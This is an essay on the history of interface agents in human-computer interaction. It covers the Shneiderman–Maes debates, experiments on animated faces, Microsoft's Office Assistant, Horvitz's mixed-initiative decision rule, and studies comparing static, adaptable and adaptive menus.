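**They reduce control.** Shneiderman's examples were pilots who switch off automatic controls and people who doubt that they can program a video recorder. Neither device looks human. The video recorder is also an odd example because its owners had trouble giving it instructions, and delegation might have made that easier.

Shneiderman argued that human-like agents undermine responsibility. He complained that their advocates usually avoided the question of who was responsible for failures, and rarely designed agents so that users could monitor their performance. He contrasted this with financial, medical and military systems, which give detailed feedback because operators accept responsibility for what happens. This is a good argument for monitoring, but he offered no experiment on whether a human face leads people to blame the program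 instead of themselves.

Most of this evidence is about software that adapts or acts on its own, so removing the face would not necessarily address it. Adding faces did not address it either in Newt, a news filter from Maes's group. Newt used cartoon characters that changed posture when the user looked at their topics. Users who knew how Newt worked could connect the characters' behaviour with what the program was doing, and trusted it. The others neither understood nor trusted the characters.

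### Experiments with faces

In 1994 Walker, Sproull and Subramani asked people to complete a questionnaire on a computer. One group read the questions as text, while two other groups heard them from a synthetic talking face. The groups that heard the talking face spent more time, wrote more comments and made fewer mistakes.

The talking face added both a voice and a picture to the text, so the comparison between the two faces is more informative. They differed only in their eyebrows, whose inner ends were drawn in and down on one face to make it look stern. People questioned by the stern face took longer, commented more and made fewer mistakes than those questioned by the neutral face, but liked both the face and the experience less. The stern face might therefore be useful for getting better answers in a survey, but would probably be a poor choice for selling software.

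Takeuchi's group at Sony gave people playing a card game help from either an arrow or a synthetic face. People found the arrow useful and reliable, and the face entertaining. The face also took more effort and distracted them from the game, because they tried to interpret its expressions.

In *Agents with Faces*, Koda (1996) tested characters in a poker game on the web, work she and Maes also published that year. More than 1,000 people visited the site and 157 answered a questionnaire. The respondents were mostly young men, and almost half opposed putting faces in interfaces. In one of her five experiments, 25 people played against a cartoon woman and an "invisible man", shown as a white square, that both used the same strategy.

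| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Cartoon woman | White square | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 3.64 | 3.80 | No |
| Likable | 5.08 | 3.72 | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Engaging | 4.60 | 3.32 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Comfortable to play with | 4.88 | 3.36 | Yes (p < 0.01) |

People liked the face whether or not they favoured faces in general, and said it did not distract them. But poker players expect to see their opponents, so a white square at the table may have looked as if something was missing. The cartoon woman's expressions also reflected her hand, so her face was useful to watch. The result is much better evidence for faces in games than for faces in a mail program.

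Koda also compared first impressions with opinions after play. When 16 students saw only still pictures, they rated a cartoon man more intelligent than a cartoon dog (3.88 against 2.63) but found the dog more likable. Among 23 other people who had played against both, the intelligence ratings were almost equal (3.73 for the man and 3.82 for the dog), and the difference in likability had also disappeared. Koda concluded that people judge a character by its competence once they have worked with it.

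Her interviews complicate this conclusion. Every player followed the same strategy, but seven people who took part in all the experiments each believed that the players had different strategies and personalities. One was sure that a player had changed tactics to beat him, and another thought that a player bluffed a lot. The faces had led people to form detailed but false explanations of how the program worked, which is a more serious problem when supervising an agent than when playing cards.

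People's ratings also varied with their attitude to faces in interfaces. In an experiment with 20 people, those who favoured faces thought the player with honest expressions was the most intelligent, while those who opposed them gave the highest rating to the player with a stoic expression. Koda therefore recommended letting users choose.

A year later, James Lester and his colleagues at North Carolina State University reported a "persona effect". One hundred middle-school students used a program that taught them about plants with the help of an animated character. The researchers varied how much advice the character gave and in what form. Students viewed the experience very positively, even when the character gave no advice. However, every group had a character, so the researchers could not tell whether students would have liked the program as much without one.

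Lester later worked with Moreno, Mayer and colleagues (2001) on the missing comparison. They varied separately whether students heard or read the agent's words and whether its image appeared on the screen. Students remembered more and solved new problems better when they heard the words. Seeing the agent made no difference to their test scores, whether it was a fictional character or a video of a human face. This also casts doubt on how much of the advantage over text that Walker found came from the picture, although answering a questionnaire is a different task from learning.

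These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Koda and Lester measured mainly what people thought of a character, while Moreno's group measured what they learned. The task also matters. Walker thought that because a face holds attention, it could improve performance on simple tasks and harm it on complex ones. Dehn and van Mulken (2000) reviewed the research in *The impact of animated interface agents* and argued that it made little sense to ask whether animated agents help in general. Researchers needed to ask which kind of agent affects which response, and in which kind of task.

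Later reviews could still give different impressions, depending on what the studies compared. Foster (2007) found that agents with suitable gestures and expressions improved the interaction in almost all the studies she surveyed. But these studies compared versions of an agent with each other or tested how its behaviour affected people's view of its speech. By 2007 researchers had also combined 25 experiments that compared interfaces with and without a visible agent. Adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variation in results, and it affected people's opinions more than their behaviour.

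### Microsoft Bob and the Office Assistant

Microsoft meanwhile brought characters to a much larger public with Bob, released in 1995 as a simpler way for families to use a home computer. Programs appeared as objects in the rooms of a cartoon house, and an animated guide, by default a dog called Rover, offered choices in speech balloons. Koda describes Bob as based on the Stanford research on social responses. Bob's designers expected people to find one source of guidance less overwhelming than a screen full of options.

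Microsoft withdrew Bob in 1996. Its failure is poor evidence against characters, because Bob also needed more memory than many home computers had, and its cartoon house replaced an interface that people could use in other programs. Windows 95, released a few months after Bob, made the ordinary interface easier for beginners.

The company tried again with the Office Assistant in Office 97. The default character was Clippit, a large-eyed paperclip that almost everyone called Clippy. The Assistant answered questions typed in ordinary English and offered help unasked. If someone began a document with "Dear" and a name, a balloon appeared with the words "It looks like you're writing a letter" and an offer to help. The Assistant drew partly on Lumiere, a Microsoft research project on working out what help a user needs.

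Many users found the paperclip irritating, and it became a standard joke about computers. In 2001 Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP and advertised the release with a campaign about Clippy losing his job. Office 2003 installed the Assistant only if the user asked for it, and Office 2007 removed it.

### The paperclip or the interruptions?

Clippy may have failed because people disliked having a cartoon character in a program they used for work, or because they disliked software that was bad at guessing when they wanted help. Microsoft introduced both at once, so Clippy's unpopularity does not show which was responsible.

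Bad guesses annoyed people even when no character was involved. Cave reports in *Artificial Stupidity* (2001) that Lanier lost patience with Microsoft Word because it kept capitalizing the "i" in "tele-i", his abbreviation for "tele-immersion". Lanier knew how to turn the feature off but thought that most people did not. He was equally annoyed that PowerPoint shrank his text when he added words. Lanier was hostile to this kind of software, but his complaint was about its decisions, not its appearance.

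A character could also be acceptable when the program's guess about what the user needed was better. Cypher's Eager, which finished repeated tasks, offered its help through a small smiling cat. Even Shneiderman acknowledged that the results of a test with seven people were encouraging on two specific tasks, though he added that the method had proved hard to generalise. Eager offered help after the user had done the same thing twice, whereas the word "Dear" shows that someone is probably writing a letter but not that she needs help with it.

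The evidence against the character comes mostly from studies of attention. Takeuchi's card players had to make an effort to interpret a face, and most of Koda's poker players said they looked more at the faces than at the messages on the table. This was part of the fun in poker, but a moving figure beside a document distracts the user from writing, even when it is offering no help. Users could replace the paperclip with a dog, a cat or a caricature of Einstein, but these were animated too, so changing the character would not have removed the distraction.

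The two causes probably made each other worse. The student in the Guides project was angry about a suggestion that made no sense to her, but she directed her anger at the preacher and felt he had betrayed her. Similarly, a badly timed tip may be a nuisance in an ordinary window but seem rude when it comes from a figure that stares at the user. Microsoft could have tested this by comparing four versions of Word, with or without the paperclip and with help offered either when the user typed "Dear" or when the user showed signs of difficulty, such as repeatedly using undo.

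When Microsoft turned the paperclip off in Office XP, it kept Word's automatic corrections. It added a small button beside each correction that let the user reverse the change or stop Word from making it again.

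## 1997: The debates between Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997, when Microsoft's paperclip assistant was still new, Shneiderman and Maes debated agents at two conferences. They already knew each other's views well. CHI '95's *Dealing With Complexity* (1995) lists both on a panel about uniting agents with direct manipulation, before anyone billed them as opponents. Maes and colleagues promised that the second debate would balance serious discussion with entertainment, and CHI 97's *Advance Program* (1997) schedules it for 90 minutes on Wednesday morning.

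The transcript that Shneiderman and Maes published comes almost entirely from the first debate, in January. Each had 15 minutes to make a case and five to reply, and then the audience asked questions.

### Shneiderman's case: show everything and let people look

Shneiderman said responsibility would be the central issue, but he began with how much people can take in visually. A typical screen showed about 40 icons in two or three windows. He thought people could cope with 4,000 or more if the items were arranged well.

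Shneiderman's first example was FilmFinder, which displayed about 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged from left to right by year and from bottom to top by popularity in video shops. A user could drag a slider to remove films longer than, say, two hours, press a button to keep only dramas, and zoom in on recent hits. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared, and clicking on one showed a description and the cast.

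The dots changed within 100 milliseconds of each movement, so a user could see which restriction had removed a film. Shneiderman wrote in his conference paper that people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for house-hunters than by typing questions in ordinary language. He did not compare either program with an agent that had learned the user's taste.

Shneiderman then showed the same technique applied to 4,700 young offenders in Maryland. Each dot represented one person, with age on the horizontal axis and the number of days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan on the vertical axis. The rules allowed 25 days, and many of the dots were well above that. The display also contained unexpected yellow lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found young people from one county who had all come in on the same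 day, charged with possessing narcotics. Their dots lined up because officials had put them all on treatment plans at the same time. Shneiderman found it hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

The example is good evidence that people notice things they were not looking for, but weaker evidence against agents. The overdue cases were probably the more important discovery, and a simple rule could have counted them. The drug cases stood out only because someone had chosen to plot waiting times. All 4,700 records had the same few fields, which made it possible to draw them.

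Another program, LifeLines, better illustrated Shneiderman's point about responsibility. Its first screen showed all of a youth's court cases, placements and reviews as lines, along with critical facts such as a risk of suicide. An official who has seen the whole history can reasonably answer for her decisions. If a program had selected a few entries for her, she could say that she never saw the rest.

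### Maes's case: a changing network and untrained users

Maes thought such displays suited a kind of computing that was disappearing. Twenty years earlier, one person used one computer, and every file was where that person had put it. By 1997 the screen was becoming a window onto a network that other people changed constantly and nobody had organised. Users had changed too, from trained professionals to consumers who could not program a video recorder, and they had more and more tasks to keep track of. Maes said that in other areas of life, people with too much to do eventually delegate, as professors do to students.

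The Web is the strongest argument against FilmFinder, because web pages share few fields like the year and length that every film has. But Maes went too far when she said that nobody could visualise the Web in any way. Shneiderman had just described a display from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that arranged text documents into mountains and clusters, so even text without neat fields could be visualised. A map of the Web would have been much harder to keep up to date, though, because the Web is so large and changes so often.

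Both sides used the video recorder as an example. Maes saw its blinking 12:00 as proof that people needed help. The CHI 97 press release gave the opposing view, that newer recorders set their clocks from a broadcast signal but such simple agents would not scale up to complex problems. These recorders follow a fixed rule, so their success is weak evidence about programs that infer what someone wants.

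Maes described several agents from her laboratory, which differed in how much they could do without the user:

| Agent | What it relied on | What it did | What a mistake might cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letizia | The web pages the user had visited | Looked ahead through nearby links and recommended pages | A glance at a dull page |
| Remembrance Agent | The text on the user's screen | Brought up related messages, such as one she had forgotten to answer | A moment's distraction |
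| Yenta | Her mail and files | Compared interests with other people's Yentas and suggested introductions | An unwanted introduction, or an interest revealed to a stranger |
| Kasbah | Prices and a deadline that she set | Bought or sold second-hand books and CDs | A few dollars |

Letizia was designed to tolerate frequent mistakes. Lieberman (1997), in *Autonomous Interface Agents*, explained that people browsing the Web tend to follow one link after another and miss good pages nearby. While the user read a page, Letizia searched every page one link away, then every page two links away, and started again when she opened another page. It looked for words that were common on a page but rare elsewhere, and it built a profile of her interests from the pages she chose. If she had been reading about France and then about jazz, and later opened a calendar of events in Boston, Letizia could bring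 up a French jazz festival a couple of links away. The page appeared in a separate window, which she could ignore.

Lieberman admitted that counting words was not very reliable. He thought this mattered little, because choosing a web page is not a critical decision and Letizia could soon suggest another. He believed such agents should suggest rather than act. He also accepted that some people would find a constantly changing window distracting.

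Kasbah did act for its users. A student selling a U2 album could tell it to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and wait until near the end of two months to lower the price. It then negotiated with other people or their agents. But the seller set the limits and the strategy, so Kasbah was closer to a rule than to a program that learns its owner's preferences. Maes had tested it with 200 people and was preparing a trial for 15,000 at MIT, but she gave no results in the debate.

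### The car mechanic

Maes answered three criticisms of agents by comparing their use to taking a car to a mechanic. Some opponents said that a good visual interface was better than an agent. She replied that she would not fix her engine even if it had a perfect interface, because she did not want to. Lanier worried that agents make people dumb, and she answered that she did not need to learn about cars as long as she could always call a mechanic. The third criticism was that using an agent means giving up all control. She replied that she gave up only the details of the repair, and was happy to do so if the result was more or less satisfactory.

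The comparison is a good argument against the claim about interfaces, because a better interface can make a task easier but can't make anyone want to do it.

The comparison with a mechanic works less well on control, partly because a driver can hold a mechanic to account by taking the car back, refusing to pay or suing the garage. An agent cannot pay for the damage it causes, and it was far from clear whether its maker or its user should. The driver can also check the repair, at least roughly, by seeing whether the car starts. When a news-filtering agent leaves out an article, nothing visibly fails, so the user has no reason to suspect a mistake.

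Few drivers can tell whether their mechanic really needed to replace a part, but they can ask another mechanic. It would be harder to get a second opinion on an agent that has learned one person's taste, because nobody else knows what that person would have chosen.

A mechanic also waits for the driver to bring in the car and describe the problem, whereas Maes wanted agents to take initiative. Someone who is happy to leave repairs to a garage might still object to a mechanic who started work without being asked. The comparison therefore fits Kasbah, whose user set the task and could see the price, much better than it fits Letizia.

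Maes wrote on her last slide that users must be able to understand an agent and must never feel out of control. She called this the real design challenge.

### What each side conceded

Shneiderman said that he might have written that slide himself. He celebrated a "new" Maes and read out an older passage in which she had imagined agents as living entities on the screen, with animated faces. Maes answered that the passage came from other research at the Media Laboratory, on characters in virtual worlds. Her answer was incomplete, since her own mail agent had used a caricature in 1993. She agreed that the most successful agents so far were nearly invisible, and she called it a misconception that agents need a human form.

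Shneiderman and Maes disagreed about whether Firefly had an agent. Shneiderman admired the site but found neither an agent nor the word "agent" on it, although the company had once called itself Agents, Inc. He saw only people clicking on visible choices. Maes said the site did have an agent, which kept track of each user's preferences and offered unprompted suggestions. Both descriptions were accurate. Lieberman thought the same program could be a tool to one person and an agent to another, depending on whether the user saw it as a helper.

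Shneiderman then conceded what he called half a point. He distinguished the level that users see, which should be predictable, from the level beneath it, where software could usefully adapt. When a user saves a file, the computer may compress it and store it anywhere on the disk, but the user always gets the file back. When a driver turns the key, the engine's software adjusts to the temperature and the fuel mixture. Shneiderman was willing to put Firefly's collaborative filtering at this lower level.

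Shneiderman's condition was that hidden adaptation must not interfere with the user's predictions. Firefly fits this condition less comfortably than the disk and the engine do. The user gets back the same file however the computer arranges the disk, but she gets different films when Firefly revises its estimate of her taste. Firefly's buttons are predictable but its results are not, and a recommendation she could fully predict would be of little use to her. Shneiderman had either conceded more than half a point or would have to say that predictability matters less for recommendations than for files.

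Maes conceded at least as much. She said that an agent operates an application much as a person does, so the application still needs a good interface and the user must be able to bypass the agent. She also acknowledged that no agent could predict every film she might want to see. She proposed combining the two approaches by adding to FilmFinder an agent that would highlight the parts of the display it predicted the user would like.

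Maes was less accommodating in her written statement for the March debate. She predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation" and that people would stop taking responsibility for every move the computer made. In January she had said that people should take responsibility for their agents. The two positions are compatible if a person can answer for an agent's conduct without controlling each step. Shneiderman doubted this was possible, because he thought people accept responsibility when they feel in control.

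### Questions about speech, emergencies and blind users

An audience member said Shneiderman's demonstrations were beside the point because everybody wanted good visual interfaces, and suggested that he held his position out of fear. The questioner then asked about speech, citing the Stanford finding that people inevitably treat a talking computer as a person.

Shneiderman expected speech to remain a specialised tool for disabled users and for people whose hands or eyes are busy. He said that speaking uses the short-term memory people need to solve problems, whereas they can point and think at the same time. Maes largely agreed, and added that speech systems often failed to recognise her accent. But she described work in which Lieberman taught an agent a procedure with the mouse while telling it aloud what to pay attention to. Ballas's group had found that pointing also has drawbacks when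 the hands have other work.

Another questioner, noting how often users make mistakes, asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes said she avoided such tasks because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman returned to the pilots who switch off automatic controls they cannot predict, and added that they might do so even when the controls would have helped. He said that in an emergency people cannot solve problems and can only do what they have rehearsed.

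This is a good reason to make automation predictable. But it also weakens the case for user control, because an operator who can only do what she has rehearsed will be of limited use in an emergency nobody foresaw. Neither speaker explained what a system should do when the person in charge is making the mistake.

Someone else asked how a blind person, or an older person with a narrow field of view, would use a screen full of dots. Shneiderman called the concern legitimate and said that blind users are often good at spatial tasks and could move left, right, forward and back through quite rich spaces. That might work for a menu, but a display of 4,000 dots is useful because a sighted person can take it in at a glance, and moving through it step by step loses that advantage. Maes did not address the question, though an obvious argument for agents was that a short list of suggestions can be read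 aloud.

### The autofocus camera

At the March debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to photograph the event. It focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the picture, but Wexelblat did not know this and pointed it at the stage. The camera focused on the poster in the background, and almost all the slides were unusable.

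Shneiderman concluded that agents don't always do what people expect and that using them well takes some knowledge. He accepted some of the blame because he hadn't instructed Wexelblat. He thought Wexelblat might accept some as the user, and that the manufacturer might accept some for a design that gave too little feedback.

The story is also awkward for Shneiderman. The camera learned nothing about its owner, so it was not an agent in Maes's sense. It was more like Shneiderman's own example of the car engine, with a simple control and automatic adjustment hidden beneath it, yet it still produced a result its user had not predicted. Shneiderman's division of the blame also supports Maes's view that responsibility is a problem for software in general.

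### What they still disagreed about

Near the end, a questioner argued that once Shneiderman allowed a program to do anything unexpected, he was on a slippery slope towards agents. Shneiderman repeated that he favoured automation as long as people kept control and responsibility, and admitted that he was "sort of not answering".

When pressed on what he disliked about agents, Shneiderman said the idea led designers to neglect the interface. A leading AI researcher had told him that 30 years of work on automatic planning had largely gone to waste because users wanted to change parameters that the designers had never put on the screen. Shneiderman was also disturbed that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervising agents as a topic.

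Shneiderman wanted people to automate tasks themselves with tools rather than delegate them to agents. His conference paper gives the modest example of a car radio, where the driver tunes to a station and then holds down a button to save it. He wanted people to be able to record their actions in any graphical program, add conditions, repeat the sequence, stop it halfway and undo the damage. He distrusted programs that guessed, because he thought people would quickly stop trusting one that was occasionally wrong. But graphical interfaces still had no such recording tools after 15 years, which he called embarrassing, while Maes had working programs to show.

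The disagreement was narrower than the conference billing suggested. Maes counted programs that users had programmed themselves among the successful agents. Shneiderman could hardly object to these programs, but he did object to calling them agents, because he thought the name encouraged people to blame computers for failures that programmers or operators had caused. The larger dispute was over programs that learn. Shneiderman wanted the user to specify a task by choosing visible objects and actions, while Maes wanted the program to work out part of the task from the user's behaviour and make suggestions before being asked.

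Shneiderman and Maes also disagreed about what people enjoy. Maes thought that users sometimes want to be couch potatoes and let an agent suggest a film. Shneiderman thought that users want to feel they did the job themselves. Both could be right, even about the same person at different times. Shneiderman pleaded for studies of real users doing real tasks, but neither speaker presented one that compared an agent with a direct-manipulation interface on the same task.

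The argument continued at the 1999 World Wide Web conference, where *Agents vs. direct manipulation* (Sánchez, Etzioni and colleagues, 1999), whose co-authors included Shneiderman and Lieberman, considered which approach was better for disentangling the Web. Another panel that year, *IUI and agents for the new millennium (panel II)*, reported that intelligent interfaces were gaining acceptance and attributed earlier resistance to doubts about whether the techniques would work and fear of mistakes. Shneiderman had raised both objections, but his complaint about responsibility would apply even to an agent that worked well, because its user would still have to answer for choices she had not made.

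## 1998 to 2012: Combining the two, and experiments on interfaces that adapt

In 1997 Maes had suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder, so that people could use both approaches on one screen. Horvitz (1999) responded to the debate in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* by working out how a system that combined the two could decide when to act. He thought designers should neither use clever reasoning to patch a bad interface nor refuse automation that would save people real work.

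Horvitz blamed the trouble with agents on poor guesses about what users wanted, bad timing, failure to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and a lack of easy ways for users to start the service or correct its results. Both sides of the debate could have accepted many of his 12 principles. For example, automation should offer something better than users could get by direct manipulation, and they should be able to start or stop it directly. When the user's goal is uncertain, the program should do less but do it correctly.

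### LookOut

Horvitz tried out the principles in LookOut, a program that ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar software. If a colleague wrote, "Can we meet sometime next week?", a user scheduling the meeting by hand had to open her calendar, find the week, choose a time and type in the subject. LookOut read the message when she opened it and estimated the probability that she would want her calendar. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or went ahead.

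If LookOut went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message and filled in an appointment for her to correct and save. This colleague didn't name a day, so LookOut would open the calendar to next week and leave the rest to her. Even when LookOut guessed wrong, she was usually close to the right place in the calendar.

The user could also turn the automation off and click an icon when she wanted help. In another mode, an animated character spoke to her and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If she ignored it, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. Much like Negroponte, Horvitz wanted the software to behave like a courteous butler, but he also studied when it should offer help. He timed how long several people read a message before opening the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with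 those.

### When the program should act

LookOut's decision rule comes from decision theory, which recommends the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Horvitz scored each outcome from 0 to 1. These scores are invented:

| | She wants to schedule | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| The program acts | 1.0 | 0.6 |
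| The program does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that she wants to schedule, then:

expected utility of acting = p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.6

expected utility of doing nothing = p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1.0

The two are equal when p is 0.4, so the program should act above 0.4 and do nothing below it. To get the general rule, let B be the benefit of acting when she wants help (here 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6) and C the cost of acting when she does not (1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4). Acting is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives the threshold:

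p* = C ÷ (B + C)

Now suppose she is concentrating on something else, and an unwanted calendar window would cover her work. The score for acting wrongly falls from 0.6 to 0.1, so C rises to 0.9 and the threshold to 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6. If the probability is 0.5, the program should act in the earlier case but not in this one.

Asking her adds a third option. A question is usually less useful than simply doing what she wants, but less of a nuisance than doing something she doesn't want. If asking scores 0.85 when she wants to schedule and 0.8 when she does not, the same method gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting:

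| Situation | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong action costs little (C = 0.4) | Below 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.57 | Above 0.57 |
| A wrong action costs a lot (C = 0.9) | Below 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.82 | Above 0.82 |
| A wrong action costs a lot, and so does a question | Below 0.60 | Never | Above 0.60 |

Making a wrong action more harmful raises only the upper threshold, because the lower one compares asking with doing nothing. In the last row, asking scores only 0.6 if she wants to schedule and 0.5 if she does not, and it is never the best choice. By Horvitz's rule, Shneiderman's objection to programs that ask permission would hold in this case but not in the other two.

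Maes's mail agent had the same two thresholds, which users set themselves. LookOut also let users set them, or it could calculate them from the scores a user gave to the outcomes.

### What the rule requires

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. LookOut got its probabilities from a statistical text classifier that Horvitz first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If only one in 20 of a user's messages is relevant, a score of 0.8 could correspond to a true probability of about 0.17, unless the program corrects for the difference. Without that correction, it would offer help when it should not. LookOut continued to learn from its user's own mail, which should have reduced this error.

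The scores are harder to obtain. Horvitz noted that they change with how deeply the user is concentrating, how much room she has on her screen and how rushed she is. LookOut supplied default scores and let users change them, but few people could say whether an unwanted calendar window deserves 0.6 or 0.1. In the example, lowering that score from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6.

The rule also treats each message separately. A user who can't tell whether the program is about to act may pause at every message to see, even when the program then makes the right choice. The four outcomes don't include these pauses, though a designer could count them as a drawback of having the program at all. This problem is close to Shneiderman's complaint about adaptive systems.

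Mutlu teaches Horvitz's paper to interaction design students as the foundational framework for proactive systems. Horvitz reported no experiment comparing LookOut with scheduling by hand, so the paper's influence comes more from its reasoning than from evidence that LookOut helped people.

### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

Horvitz had already worked on a more ambitious program that tried to tell when people using Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program, needed help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), first presented in 1998, describes how the team began by testing whether human experts could do this. People worked on spreadsheet tasks, believing that an experimental help system was watching them, but an expert in another room was watching a copy of the screen and typing the advice.

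The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but it was difficult, and their bad advice misled people, who took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. Maes's agents could make a similar mistake when they learned from suggestions that users had accepted without thinking. With experience, the experts became more cautious and began to phrase advice conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x".

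The Lumiere prototype replaced the expert with a Bayesian network, a model that uses probabilities to connect possible causes with the evidence for them. If a user stops typing, she may be stuck or the phone may have rung. If she has also just searched through several menus, she is more likely to be stuck. The prototype gave evidence less weight as the user moved on to other actions. It covered about 40 kinds of problem in Excel and also estimated whether the user would welcome help at that moment.

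When this last estimate passed a threshold, a small window offered help without interrupting her typing. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that the window contained a "volume control", a slider between "bother me less" and "bother me more" that moved the threshold. If she ignored the window, it displayed an apology and disappeared.

Office 97 included only part of this. Its Assistant covered far more ground, with up to thousands of possible goals in each program, but Horvitz and colleagues list what it lacked:

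- It kept no lasting record of the user and did not consider her skill.
- It looked at a few simple, recent actions and ignored richer patterns over time.
- When she typed a question, it did not take into account what she had just been doing.
- It did not use the estimate of whether she would welcome help. The Bayesian part offered its conclusions only when she asked.

The unrequested tips came from a fairly simple set of rules added by the Office team. Horvitz recalled that his group had worried the tips would distract people. Office 97 did not use Lumiere's method of timing its help, so the paperclip's unpopularity is weak evidence against that method. But the Lumiere prototype might not have been popular either, since even human experts had distracted people with bad advice.

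### Early tests of menus that change

Microsoft took adaptation further in Office 2000, whose menus hid the commands a person rarely used. Users could turn this off or reset it, but they could not see or edit the usage record it relied on. Shneiderman objected that such changes make software unpredictable. Researchers can test this simply with menus, by timing how long people take to find each item.

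Earlier tests had given conflicting results. In 1985 Saul Greenberg and Ian Witten found that people looked up names faster in a telephone directory that shortened the path to the names they used most. In *Dynamic versus static menus* (1989), Mitchell and Shneiderman had 63 people complete 12 tasks with fixed menus and 12 with menus that moved the most frequently chosen items to the top. People were slower with the changing menus, felt disoriented and strongly preferred the fixed ones. In 1994 Andrew Sears and Shneiderman introduced the split menu, which puts up to four frequently used items in a separate section at the top. It was at least as fast as an ordinary menu and usually faster, but it changed at most once in a session.

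### Who should choose the top four items?

Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested three versions of the split menu on 27 students. In the static version, the researchers put the best four items for the task at the top, and these never changed. In the adaptive version, the program filled two of the top places with recently used items and two with frequently used ones, and it could change an item after every selection. In the adaptable version, the top section was empty until the user moved items there with arrow buttons.

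Findlater and McGrenere based the task on 20 weeks of an office assistant's menu choices in Word. They replaced the command names with names of things such as cities and drinks, so that knowing Word would not help. With each version, students made the same 200 selections twice. They could customise the adaptable menu only during the break between rounds.

| Mean time for 200 selections, in seconds | Static | Adaptable | Adaptive |
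|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all 27 students | 327 | 411 | 354 |
| Second round, all 27 students | 307 | 319 | 332 |
| Second round, the 22 who customised properly | 302 | 301 | 327 |

In the second round, the static menu was significantly faster than the adaptive one, whichever menu people used first. The adaptable menu was also faster than the adaptive one, except among people who used the adaptable menu first. Four of the five students who did not customise properly were in that group, perhaps because they had not yet seen the value of having common items at the top. *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004), a University of British Columbia thesis, reports a follow-up that found no significant effect of earlier exposure but was too weak to rule one out.

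Fifteen students liked the adaptable menu best, eight the adaptive one and four the static one. Sixteen believed the adaptable menu made them most efficient, although it was not significantly faster than the static menu in any order. These results support Shneiderman's view that people value control, but also show that feeling efficient is not a reliable guide to speed.

The comparison put adaptation at a disadvantage, since a designer rarely knows in advance which four items someone will need. The first round was more favourable to adaptation because the adaptable menu was then an ordinary menu with an empty top section. People took 57 seconds longer with it than with the adaptive menu, although the adaptive menu had started with the researchers' ideal four items in place.

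Customising also took time, an average of 142 seconds. The 200 selections represented about four weeks of the assistant's work. Over those four weeks, customising might save her about 83 seconds compared with leaving the menu alone, based on the first-round gap between the static and adaptable menus. At that rate, she would recover the time spent customising in about seven weeks. Compared with the adaptive menu, customising would save only about 26 seconds every four weeks, so recovering the time would take more than five months, and her needs might have changed by then.

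### Copying buttons without moving them

Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006), in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, suspected that adaptation failed when it disturbed a layout people already knew. They built three adaptive versions of Word. The "split" version copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. The "moving" version took buttons from pop-up menus and put them on the main toolbar, pushing other buttons aside. The third version highlighted useful buttons in magenta.

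Twenty-six people used these versions and ordinary Word to complete flowcharts, mark up quotations and edit posters. The ways people did the work varied too much to show whether any interface was faster, but people rated the split version significantly higher than ordinary Word. They found the highlighting distracting.

In a second experiment, eight expert users clicked on buttons as their names appeared on the screen, using ordinary Word, the split version and the moving version. The program promoted the right button either 30% or 70% of the time. People were significantly faster with the split version than with ordinary Word (p = 0.003). The moving version should have saved more clicks, but the evidence that it was faster than ordinary Word was weaker (p = 0.073). Both adaptive versions worked better at 70% accuracy. With only eight people, the experiment is more useful for identifying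 a promising design than for estimating how much time it would save.

Gajos and colleagues used these results to explain the earlier conflict. Adaptation helped when the familiar layout stayed in place and the program's predictions were often correct. They suspected that the pace of change also mattered, because the split menu had worked well when it changed once per session and poorly when it could change after every selection. Greenberg and Witten's directory changed drastically and still helped, perhaps because it had over a thousand entries and nobody could learn where they all were.

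Under Horvitz's rule, copying a button instead of moving it reduces C, the harm from a wrong guess. The user wastes only a glance at the extra toolbar, so the program can reasonably guess more often.

### Is it better to be predictable or right?

A simple rule is easy to predict, but a learning program that nobody can follow may guess better. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested this trade-off with 23 people and the extra toolbar. The predictable version always showed the eight most recently used buttons. The other version replaced buttons at random, in a sequence the researchers had fixed in advance to control how often it included the right one. Each version contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time.

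| | Random, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 50% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task, in seconds | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Used the toolbar when it had the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| Found it frustrating (1 to 7) | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |

Greater accuracy saved about 20 seconds, while greater predictability had no significant effect on time. Both made people feel more in control. People were faster with the random toolbar at 70% accuracy than with the predictable one at 50%, and they found it more useful and less frustrating.

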